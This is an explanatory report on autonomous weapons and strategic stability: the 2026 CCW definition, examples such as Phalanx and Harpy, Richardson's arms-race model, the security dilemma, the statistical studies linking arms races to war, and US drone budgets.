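# Autonomous weapons: arms races, strategic stability and the ability to deactivate deployed systems

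## What autonomous weapons are and what stability means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It may fly, float, drive or be fixed to a ship's deck, and it need not use artificial intelligence. A person activates the weapon and limits what it may attack, and then sensor readings and stored target descriptions determine what it strikes. The operator may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or where and when, as the Turkish news outlet Anews noted in November 2026.

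Governments have argued about these weapons for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Much of the argument concerns the ethics of machine killing and the laws of war. A separate worry is that rival states hurrying to field faster weapons may frighten one another into attacking, or may lose control of what they have deployed. The vocabulary for this worry, including its central term, strategic stability, comes from Cold War nuclear strategy.

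### A definition by capability

In September 2026, after three years of drafting elements of a possible agreement, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus. Paragraph 25 characterises what the Group calls a "lethal autonomous weapon system". Nicole van Rooijen, head of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said in Folha de Pernambuco's *Países chegam a acordo sobre como definir armas autônomas* that states had not agreed on a definition before then.

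The paragraph came from a draft that the Group revised from session to session. The December 2025 version, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, set two conditions. The system had to be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" ("engage" is the military word for attack), and to do so "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". A weapon that met both conditions still qualified if an operator had set the target's parameters beforehand. Press accounts of the adopted text give a similar core definition. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement, describes one or more weapons, possibly working together, that carry out the whole sequence from finding a target to using force on it.

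Hours before the adoption, the Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how to read the paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. A system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter; the Group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them. A state therefore cannot take a weapon out of the category by calling it defensive or by pointing out that crews normally fire it by hand.

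He also excluded weapons used against a specific group of targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a column of tanks they have identified on a bridge. A weapon still fits the characterisation if they give it only a class of objects, such as tanks, and it works out which members of the class to attack.

Since 2012, the United States has defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes this definition from a Pentagon directive, which was reissued in 2023 with the same substance. Both the American definition and the Geneva draft are based on what the weapon can do, but the Geneva draft added "identify" to "select and engage". Because a weapon must meet every condition,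 each added function narrows the class. A weapon that chooses among objects a person has already identified meets the American definition but arguably not the Geneva one. At the September 2025 session, delegations debated a revised version of this part of the text on one day and new Red Cross wording on the weapons' critical functions on the next, as Varella (2025) reported in *Make It or Break It* for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

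Observers disagree about how much of the definition remained after the last week of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called the July version of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. The chair nonetheless circulated further suggestions on it on 31 August, which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists among the meeting's documents. After the adoption, one rights group complained to Reuters that states had apparently watered the definition down, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The paragraph is not binding. In den Bosch called it a working characterisation, and Turkey stated for the record that it regards the wording as only descriptive. The treaty's review conference in November 2026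 gave the experts two more years of work without settling whether a binding instrument will result. The paragraph is still the closest to a common definition that the major military powers have accepted.

### Four weapons near the line

The MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, has no crew on board, but it is not an autonomous weapon because it attacks only when a crew on the ground chooses to. The crew watches the drone's video, chooses the target and releases the missile over a satellite link.

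A homing missile is harder to classify because it acts alone after launch. The gunner of a Javelin, a shoulder-fired American anti-tank missile, locks the seeker on to one vehicle and fires, and the missile then steers itself while the gunner takes cover. But the gunner chose the vehicle, and the missile is meant to follow only that vehicle. The Pentagon classes such weapons separately, as semi-autonomous, and the chair's reading of paragraph 25 suggests a similar classification.

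The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and allied warships, is a human-supervised weapon, meaning an autonomous weapon whose operator watches it and can intervene to stop an attack. In its automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles, judges which are threats, and tracks and fires on them. American policy counts such weapons as autonomous because they need no further human input to attack. The value of this supervision depends on how much time the operator has. Altmann and Sauer point out that militaries can set up defensive systems of this type to leave people out of the decision altogether, because missiles and mortar shells may arrive faster than anyone can react.

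Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist who both favour a ban, prefer to call such guns automatic. The guns stay in one place or on one vehicle, fire at objects rather than people, and repeat programmed actions within tight limits. The weapons that concern Altmann and Sauer would roam open and changing surroundings for long periods. They concede that many systems fall between the two, such as those that automatically fire back at the source of incoming fire. The distinction is useful for judging risk, since a gun that protects one ship can do less unexpected harm than a swarm that searches a province. It is weak as a definition because it depends on how complicated the surroundings are, which is a matter of degree. Paragraph 25, as the chair describes it, has no such exception.

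The Harpy, a small Israeli aircraft with a built-in warhead, is an example of an autonomous weapon that operates without any supervisor. It has been on the market since the 1990s. It circles over an area, scans for types of radar signals stored in its memory, and dives on a radar it detects. The people who launch it choose the area and the type of target, and the Harpy finds the individual radar.

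These cases show that whether a weapon selects its own targets is separate from whether its operator can stop it. Nobody can control a Javelin missile in flight, although it is not autonomous. A Phalanx is autonomous, but an operator stands by to switch it off.

### What armies field in late 2026

Defensive guns and interceptors like Phalanx have been in service for decades, but reports of wider use of autonomous weapons are more recent. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer wrote that autonomous weapons, in their narrower sense, were not yet operational. By September 2026, AFP was reporting in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that countries were already developing and using weapons that select targets and apply force to them. Reuters described growing alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and InfoCom cited reports that Russia and Ukraine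 were testing fleets of autonomous drones against each other. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, was more cautious, referring to "growing reports" of deployment on the battlefield.

Neither Reuters nor Human Rights Watch linked the claim to a documented strike in which a machine, rather than a person, selected the target. There is good evidence that armies own weapons that can do this, but much less evidence of how often they let them. Anews also cautioned in November that publicly available information does not always show how far people took part in an individual attack.

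Autonomous weapons are hard to distinguish from remotely controlled ones because autonomy is largely a property of software. Altmann and Sauer suggest that the difference may be only a checkbox on an operator's screen. They judged that by 2017 an engineer could convert a remotely controlled combat drone to fire whenever a simple pattern-recognition program found a match. The converted drone would have the same airframe and warhead and leave the same wreckage. A working radio link would be weak evidence of human control to an observer on the ground, since the operator may have used it to choose the target or only to watch. A record of the data that passed between weapon and operator would settle the question, but the military that launched the weapon holds that record. That military may want to understate the weapon's autonomy after a strike on civilians, or overstate it to an enemy or a customer.

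Defining autonomous weapons by capability avoids part of this difficulty. Whether a rule covers a weapon then depends on what the weapon can do, so nobody has to reconstruct what happened on a given day. The difficulty remains for anyone trying to measure how autonomous today's wars are.

### Strategic stability and its two parts

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals feel no pressure to start or escalate a war they do not want. The concept applies to governments that would both prefer peace but face pressure to fight because of the weapons they own. It does not cover a government that wants a war and expects to win it, because such a government will upset any balance.

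In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, defined two parts of strategic stability, and Altmann and Sauer build on its definitions. The first is arms-race stability, which the OTA described as "the effect of planned deployments on the scope and pace of the arms race". A planned weapon is destabilising in this sense if one side's deployment of it is likely to lead the other side to deploy something in reply, and that reply is likely to lead the first side to deploy more than it did before. A large arsenal is not destabilising in itself, and neither is a single reply that leads to no further deployments.

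Crisis stability, the second part, concerns the days or minutes when war seems possible. The OTA used the term for how far the characteristics of the forces on each side "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons". A weapon harms crisis stability if it gives leaders more reason to attack, and especially "to attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information". Leaders may want to attack because striking first gives them an advantage, or because waiting is dangerous. A leader who fears waiting may act on a report that an hour's checking would have shown to be false.

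The OTA was writing about nuclear weapons, while the autonomous weapons now in use are conventional, but its idea of stability extends fairly easily to conventional weapons. European governments, the United States and the Soviet Union applied it to tanks and artillery in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, whose preamble commits the parties to eliminating the capability for surprise attack. Altmann and Sauer broaden the idea to include escalation, both from peace to war and, once fighting has begun, to a higher level of violence, above all from conventional to nuclear weapons. This includes unintended escalation, which no political leader chose and which results from error, accident or misread actions. The OTA's wording is all about incentives, so it fits a leader considering an attack better than a malfunction that starts the shooting.

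### How one weapon can damage both parts

The standard Cold War example of a destabilizing weapon is the ballistic missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which carries several nuclear warheads and sends each to a different target. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a side that fires all its missiles destroys 50 silos and has nothing left against the 50 surviving missiles, so striking first puts it at a disadvantage. If each missile carries ten warheads, 20 missiles carry the 200 warheads needed to destroy all 100 silos, and the attacker still has 80 missiles afterward.

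The rival can make the same calculation, so each side knows that whoever fires first may strip the other of its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Each also knows that the other knows this, which weakens crisis stability although neither side wants war. According to Altmann and Sauer, MIRVs dramatically increased fears of a first strike and the pressure to launch on warning. Launching on warning means firing in the 10 to 30 minutes between the alarm and the landing of the enemy's warheads, which makes a faulty alarm far more dangerous.

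The same missile damages arms-race stability. On the figures above, each new ten-warhead missile threatens five silos, so a defender that responds by adding silos must build five for each missile. It will look for other responses, such as multiple warheads of its own, missile defences, or launchers that an attacker cannot find, and the rival will have to respond to those.

Altmann and Sauer describe the two parts of stability as closely connected, each affecting the other. An arms race produced MIRVs, which made crises more dangerous. Fear of a disarming strike then gave states a motive to spread their warheads over more kinds of carrier, including nuclear submarines, and this intensified the race. The same weapon can also harm one part of stability and help the other. Nuclear submarines added to the competition, but they were hard for an attacker to find, so their owners had less reason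 to fire in haste. Anyone who calls a new weapon "destabilising" therefore has to specify which part of stability it harms and how.

The two definitions raise two questions about autonomous weapons. The first is whether competition over them leads each side to answer a deployment with a larger one. The second is whether it makes attack more likely, either because a leader sees an advantage in striking first or because fast machines turn a false alarm into a battle that nobody ordered. A third question, which the OTA's definitions don't cover, is whether anyone can still stop an autonomous weapon once it is deployed. A ballistic missile can't turn back after launch either, but it flies to a place that people chose, while an autonomous weapon can go on selecting targets for as long as its power and ammunition last.

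## How arms races work and whether they lead to war

An arms race is a competition in which rivals expand or improve their forces in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. Two countries that both buy more weapons are not racing if each is arming against somebody else. *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016) reports that most scholars trace both the term and the practice to the nineteenth century, when industry began to change weapons quickly and governments felt pressed to keep up. In 1894 William Randal Cremer, a Radical member of the British parliament, attacked an increase in the navy's budget as a "mad race of naval expenditures".

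Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War began, later wrote that great armaments "lead inevitably to war". In his account, each country sees what the other builds and builds weapons in response. He may be right about how armaments grow even if he was wrong that they inevitably lead to war. The United States and the Soviet Union responded to each other's weapons for four decades without going to war with each other.

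### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician, meteorologist and Quaker, put the idea of mutual reaction into a pair of equations. Let x stand for one country's armaments and y for its rival's, measured for example by yearly military spending:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's armaments grow or shrink. The term ky is the country's reaction to its rival. If k is 0.5, each unit of armament the rival holds adds half a unit a year to the growth of the country's own armaments. The term ax is the burden of the armaments the country already has, which Richardson called fatigue and expense, and it slows further growth. The constant g is grievance, the ambitions or resentments that would lead the country to arm even against an unarmed neighbour, and it is negative if goodwill outweighs them. The letters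 l, b and h are the rival's equivalents of k, a and g.

Both countries stop building when both speeds are zero, that is, when ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving the two together gives

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

If both grievances are positive, these levels are positive only when ab is greater than kl. The same condition determines whether the countries reach them. If the first country adds one extra unit, the level at which its rival would settle rises by l/b units, which in turn raises the level at which the first country would settle by kl/ab of a unit. When kl is smaller than ab, each round of reaction is weaker than the one before, and the build-up levels off. When kl is larger, each round is stronger, and the build-up keeps growing.

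Grievances affect how heavily armed the two countries end up, but not whether the race settles, because they do not appear in the condition for settling. That condition multiplies the two countries' reactions, so a weak reaction by one government can offset a strong reaction by the other.

Two examples show how much depends on the reactions. In both, a and b are 1, both grievances are 10, and the countries start with no arms. When k and l are 0.5, each country's armaments grow at a rate of 10 − 0.5x. Each adds arms at a rate of 10 units a year at the start and 5 a year once both have 10 units, and growth stops when both have 20. When k and l are 1.2, the rate is 10 + 0.2x. Each country adds arms at a rate of 14 units a year when it has 20 and 30 a year when it has 100, and the growth never ends. The formula for the settling point gives −50, which is an impossible level of armament.

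Strong reactions can also lead to disarmament. If k and l stay at 1.2 but the grievances are replaced with goodwill of the same size, g and h become −10. Two equally armed countries then race if each begins with more than 50 units, and disarm if each begins with fewer.

The model does not represent governments making choices, looking ahead or bargaining. It also leaves out war. A real country whose spending grew without limit would run out of money, change its policy or fight, and the equations don't predict which. Because the model measures armaments with a single number, a fortress and a bomber of the same price count as equal, and the number would barely change if a software update made a weapon autonomous at almost no cost.

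### The security dilemma

Richardson's equations take the reaction terms k and l as given, without explaining why some governments react strongly and others hardly at all. The American political scientist Robert Jervis offered an explanation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so that they respond in kind. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

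Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that Britain should build a line whatever Russia did, because the line would bring a defensive advantage if Russia built nothing and would cancel Russia's advantage if Russia built one too. He conceded that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up no better off. He did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

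In Jervis's account, two conditions determine how severe the dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance, or whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This balance affects arms races through the relative cost of attack and defence. If one dollar of defences offsets two dollars of attacking forces, a country whose rival spends an extra $100 million on attacking forces can restore its safety for $50 million. If the rival feels obliged to respond to that, it needs to spend even less. Each response is smaller than the one before, so the two sides settle, which is Richardson's condition in words. If attack is cheaper than defence, each response is larger than the one before.

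The balance also affects crises, because waiting is dangerous for both sides when attackers have the advantage. When defenders have it, a government that fears attack does best to man its defences and wait, and its neighbour can safely do the same.

The other condition is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis's example is the submarine-launched nuclear missile. It can destroy cities in retaliation but is a poor weapon against the other side's submarines, so either side can build more without endangering the other's force. Equipment for hunting submarines would be threatening, and a state that wanted to reassure its rival could decline to buy it. Jervis admits that the distinction is less clear in practice, because navies also want such equipment to protect merchant ships.

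Combining the two conditions gives four situations.

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | The most dangerous case. Even a satisfied state must arm like an aggressor, and a crisis gives both sides reason to strike first. | The dilemma remains but is milder. States can often find policies that leave both of them secure. |
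| **Offensive and defensive weapons differ** | States can arm without threatening anyone, but aggression can succeed. Purchases of offensive weapons give warning. | The safest case. Aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy and have little chance of success. |

Jervis thought that most of history came closest to the top right of this table. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left, but only because its leaders misjudged their own weapons. They remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected the next war to be short, so they reacted strongly to one another's military budgets. Jervis is therefore not surprised that Richardson's theory fits the period well. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and he argues that Europe could have been in the safest of the four situations if its leaders had understood this.

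That argument makes the theory harder to test, since a researcher has to decide whether to measure the weapons or what generals believed about them. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) calls the empirical support for the theory "decidedly mixed". The major powers have been at peace with one another since nuclear weapons appeared, and states that share a border have fought far more often than states that do not. Both facts support the theory, because nuclear weapons and distance help the defender, but each has other possible explanations. For example, neighbours also have more to quarrel about.

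Trager (2024) raises a different objection in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, arguing that states fare worst when attackers have a moderate advantage. A very large advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be short and do comparatively little damage. With a moderate advantage, states must arm heavily to deter attack, and the wars that still occur are larger, longer and more destructive. If this is right, the effect of a weapon that strengthens attackers depends on the balance between offense and defense that rivals start from.

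### Spirals and deterrence

Jervis's argument underlies the spiral model. Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, describes it in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* as an account of how states that want only security can fuel competition and strain their relations. Each side arms out of fear and takes the other's arming as a sign of hostility, which makes both more afraid. On this view, an arms race makes war more likely, and restraint can break the cycle.

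The deterrence model assumes a rival that wants more than security. Such a rival attacks when it expects to win with few losses, so a threatened state keeps the peace by ensuring that an attack would bring heavy losses, and restraint invites aggression. The old Latin advice that whoever wants peace should prepare for war expresses the same idea.

The two models imply opposite policies, but each can be correct for a different kind of opponent. A government seldom knows which kind it faces, and if offensive and defensive weapons look alike, it cannot tell from what its rival buys.

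Some theorists go further and hold that an arms race can produce peace. *Arms Races and War Initiation* examines a well-known version of this view by Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito, who argued that certain arms races lead to peace and certain disarming races to war. When both nuclear arsenals are small, each side may be tempted to destroy the other's in one blow. That temptation disappears once both sides have second-strike capability, meaning enough missiles would survive any attack to retaliate. It returns if both then disarm far enough. The paper objects that the result depends on questionable assumptions about when leaders would launch a nuclear attack and what nuclear war would be like.

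In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether building up arms is the best way for a state to protect itself in its situation. If it is, the state is right to arm even when arming may provoke a war, because its alternatives are worse. A build-up that poorly fits the state's situation leaves it less safe and makes war unnecessarily likely. Glaser calls races driven by such build-ups suboptimal, and these are the ones he considers dangerous.

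His wider theory gives three circumstances in which a state that wants only security may need to race: attackers have the advantage, the state is declining while its rival grows, or a new technology has made obsolete the weapons in which it was ahead. Because a dangerous situation can cause both an arms race and a war, finding that races often precede wars does not prove that the states would have been safer without racing.

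Arms races may also begin because neither side knows how much the other can or will spend. If two states could foresee the outcome, they could settle early and save the cost of racing. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* treats racing as a costly way to learn what the other side can or will spend. If a race does reveal this, the side that learns it cannot keep up has a reason to make concessions.

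A state that is losing an arms race may have a reason to attack while it still can. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes how Hitler concluded in 1939 that the race had turned against him, because Germany's rivals had greater resources and more spare capacity in their economies. Rather than back down, he risked a general war by invading Poland. The case doesn't fit neatly with the model in which fear drives arms races, because Hitler wanted far more than security. It doesn't fit the deterrence model neatly either, because his rivals' rearmament gave him a reason to hurry instead of stopping him.

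### Counting disputes and wars

Theory allows for either result, so political scientists have tried to settle the question with data. They usually study militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, and compare how often these disputes become wars when the two states have been in an arms race and when they have not.

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) gave the argument its modern form. For each dispute, Wallace multiplied the two sides' recent rates of military growth, smoothed to remove yearly jumps, and treated a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. He concluded that arms races were at least an important early warning of war, and drew implications for the American debate over the SALT II arms treaty.

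Critics attacked both Wallace's index and his list of disputes. The index multiplied the two sides' growth rates, so it could be high when only one side was building quickly. Growth of 20 per cent against 2 per cent gives 40, while two rivals each growing at 6 per cent give only 36. Wallace also split the world wars into separate pairs of countries, so a war with three states on each side could produce nine apparent confirmations that were hardly independent. One of his cases was the Soviet Union against Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was almost over.

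Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, tried to replicate Wallace's finding with disputes among major powers between 1816 and 1970. Only 13 of his 86 disputes followed an arms race, and 3 of those 13 became wars, compared with 9 of the other 73. Diehl counted 12 wars in total, while Wallace had counted 26.

More than a decade later, Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested the measures that Diehl and another critic, Michael Horn, had proposed against the competing lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and war whichever measure and list she used. Removing the contested pairs from the world wars did not substantially change the result. The table includes one of her tests, which applies Diehl's measure to a larger set of 257 disputes.

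| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars | Wars to expect after races if racing made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 7.4 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.8 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 6.4 |

The last column gives the number of wars expected if disputes after an arms race led to war at each study's overall rate. Diehl's 86 disputes produced 12 wars, a rate of 14 per cent, so the 13 that followed an arms race should have produced about two. He found three, and the difference could easily be chance. Sample's test found 14 wars where about six would be expected, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly three times in 10,000.

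Diehl's and Sample's results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Both show a higher rate of war after an arms race, about double in Diehl's figures and triple in Sample's, but Diehl's 13 races are too few to establish a doubling. Neither result supports Grey's claim that war follows "inevitably". In Sample's test, nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war, and more than half of the wars began without a preceding arms race.

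All three counts include only cases in which a confrontation had already broken out, a problem that better coding cannot fix. If an arms race deterred two rivals from provoking each other, there would be no dispute to list, and the counts would miss that success. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) addressed this by identifying arms races independently of disputes, among pairs of states that historians class as strategic rivals, from 1816 to 1993. This made it possible to check whether rivals in arms races had fewer confrontations than other rivals. They had more confrontations and more wars. This is the strongest statistical evidence against the deterrence model, because the study's method could have detected deterrence.

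The association between arms races and war leaves open whether the races cause the wars. States that hate and fear each other are more likely both to race and to fight, and they might fight just as often if something prevented them from racing. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), Crescenzi and Diehl responded to Sample by urging researchers to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to address this question by modelling the outbreak of disputes and their escalation to war as distinct processes, and racing remained associated with both. *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl, found that races occur mainly within established rivalries and that the link with war depends on that setting.

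Controlling for rivalry helps, but hostility between the same two rivals varies over time. A government that expects war next year will arm this year, and the data will then show an arms race followed by a war that the race did not cause. To rule this out, researchers would need to know why each government was arming. Nioutsikos, writing on Greece and Turkey, argues that this line of research has stalled because such motives are difficult to capture. The evidence is good enough to treat an arms race as a warning, as Wallace proposed, and to doubt that racing generally keeps the peace. It does not show how many wars would have been avoided if the states had not raced.

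### The Anglo-German naval race

The race Grey watched from office began in 1898, when Germany passed the first of several laws to build a large battle fleet. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and more heavily gunned than its predecessors that it made existing fleets obsolete, including Britain's. Britain had been far ahead in the older ships and now had to rebuild its lead. Glaser thinks this is one of the circumstances in which a state may need to race.

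Both sides understood that they were racing. Mahnken and colleagues record that in January 1907 Admiral Eduard Capelle, an adviser to the German navy secretary Alfred von Tirpitz, warned that building battleships faster would give Germany the stigma of having started an arms race. The next year Lord Esher, a British courtier who lobbied for the armed forces, demanded two ships for every one that Germany built. In Richardson's terms Esher wanted a reaction of 2, so with a and b at 1 the race could settle only if Germany answered each British ship with less than half a ship of its own.

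Britain and Germany disagreed about which of them was threatening the other. Grey told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring British forces any closer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British tended to overlook that their own navy threatened German trade and colonies in any quarrel, whether or not they intended it to. The Germans saw a means of coercion in a fleet that the British considered purely defensive, as one would expect from the security dilemma. The German fleet's purpose fits the spiral model less well, since Germany wanted more than safety.

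By Glaser's test, the programme was a poor way to protect Germany. By 1912 Britain was clearly outbuilding Germany, and the German government turned its attention and money back to the army. The fleet had meanwhile helped turn Britain, in many respects a natural ally, into an opponent.

The naval race between Britain and Germany would appear in a count like Wallace's as an arms race that ended in war, but the ships had little to do with how the war began. Naval commanders knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns made an attack on an enemy's harbours hopeless, so in August 1914 each fleet prepared to defend itself. The battleships had damaged arms-race stability without giving either navy a reason to strike first. The pressure to strike first came from the armies, because each general staff believed that whichever side moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, and that the other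 side believed the same.

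## Whether states are in an arms race over autonomous weapons

States cannot count each other's autonomous weapons by looking, as British and German planners could count battleships in each other's shipyards before 1914, because autonomy depends largely on software. Evidence of an arms race therefore has to come from budgets, official statements and the weapons used in combat, and much of it concerns drones in general, not only autonomous ones.

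Altmann and Sauer wrote in the introduction to a 2017 article that autonomous weapons are "bound to foment an arms race", but in the section that argues the point they conclude only that developing them could well trigger one. They base this on the military value of speed, the civilian origin of the technology, the ease of copying software, and the likelihood that rivals would follow whoever deployed first.

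### From one deployment to many

A drone that decides on board does not have to wait for an operator's command, so it can fire before a remotely controlled one. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, who said in March 2016 that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events move faster than humans can react. Work conceded that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force the United States to reconsider.

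Speed is an advantage when machines fight machines or a missile is seconds away from a ship. It matters much less when a drone attacks a parked howitzer, which will probably stay there long enough for a person to decide whether to strike.

Civilian industry supplies much of what an autonomous weapon needs. Altmann and Sauer give the example of lidar, the laser sensor that helps self-driving cars see, which had fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Building such weapons requires no ores or centrifuges, so export controls have few points at which to stop a state. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) provides later evidence for their point about civilian technology. It reports that Russia's Lancet, a small aircraft that dives on its target and explodes, carries a commercial Nvidia computer module for recognising targets at the end of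 its flight.

They also cite an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. A state that can buy a few parts from many suppliers may still depend on one of them when it needs a hundred thousand. The United States has also had trouble getting drones in large numbers. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that unreliable hardware and supply bottlenecks delayed Replicator, an American programme launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones.

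Software is easier to obtain than hardware, since a spy can steal it over a network and copy it at no cost. Altmann and Sauer therefore expected no country to keep a technical lead for long. They thought any country already developing armed drones could add some autonomy, and the number of these countries had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016.

A stolen program may not work as well for the state that steals it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that machine-learning systems often perform much worse outside the conditions in which engineers trained and tuned them. For example, a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. A state that copies such a model for use on different terrain also needs new data and tests.

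Altmann and Sauer conclude that if a leading state deployed autonomous weapons, it would be comparatively easy, "and thus very likely", for others to do the same. Ease alone does not make this likely, as many countries could make chemical weapons and choose not to. A government also needs a reason to deploy autonomous weapons, and may find one when it is unsure how much they will matter. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that policymakers in this position may overestimate the weapons' importance because they fear investing too little.

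Even if other states followed, they would have responded only once, and an arms race requires repeated responses. Cheap parts and copied software explain why autonomous weapons might spread to many countries, but not why any country would keep adding to them. The argument from speed does explain this, because a state has an advantage only while its machines react faster than its rival's. Once the rival catches up, both sides have reason to look for a faster system.

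### Scharre's spending test

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, disputes the label "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He applies Wallace's definition, under which two comparable rivals must both increase military spending abnormally fast because of pressure from each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 to 25 per cent.

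Scharre accepts that the United States and China are comparable rivals whose defence policies depend heavily on each other, but he thinks military spending on AI does not support the claim that they are in an arms race. One estimate put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. He also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, so a country that adopts it is not necessarily arming.

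The comparison with electricity is fair for military AI as a whole, which includes software for maintenance and logistics, but not for autonomous weapons, which are weapons rather than a general-purpose technology. The spending test could miss a race in software entirely, just as Richardson's single measure of armaments would barely register a software update. Scharre acknowledges that AI systems are hard to count.

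He thinks the competition could be harmful. He describes it as a security dilemma in which each state automates to keep up with the others, and he allows that there could be an "arms race in speed", in the sense that biologists use "arms race" for predators and prey evolving in response to each other. Both sides may end up with less control over their forces and no advantage over each other.

### American and Chinese programmes

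The Pentagon has sought far more money for drones and other uncrewed systems since Scharre wrote. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which oversees them, received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for the group, about 237 times as much.

Part of that jump comes from accounting. A Pentagon official said the request combines all the department's uncrewed programmes, including training and maintenance, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The official did not say how much of the increase is new funding. The group would have up to five years to spend the money, an average of less than $11 billion a year if it used all five.

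Much of the money is also for things other than autonomy. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) lists the parts: $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" and $4.3 billion for institutional systems and staff. The part labelled as autonomy is about 8 per cent of the total. Some of the uncrewed systems to be bought may be autonomous too, but the breakdown does not show how many.

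Scharre's test concerns total military spending, where the change is larger. Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* puts the request for national defence at about $1.5 trillion, more than 40 per cent above the previous year. Sustained growth at even half that rate would count as an arms race by Wallace's figures. Drones and other uncrewed systems account for less than 4 per cent of the request, so such growth would be weak evidence of a race specifically over autonomous weapons.

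Congress also has to approve the money. McDougall (2026) reports in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* that three of the four committees responsible had worked through the proposal by 11 August. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said in October that he was seeking roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation, a separate budget procedure. Oliverio cautions that the budget documents do not show whether this $50 billion overlaps with the $53.6 billion.

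Hegseth called the $50 billion a one-time investment. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports more money for drones and counter-drone technology but argues that progress depends on steady yearly increases. Under the test, one large payment followed by flat budgets would be a burst of modernisation, while years of rapid growth would look more like an arms race.

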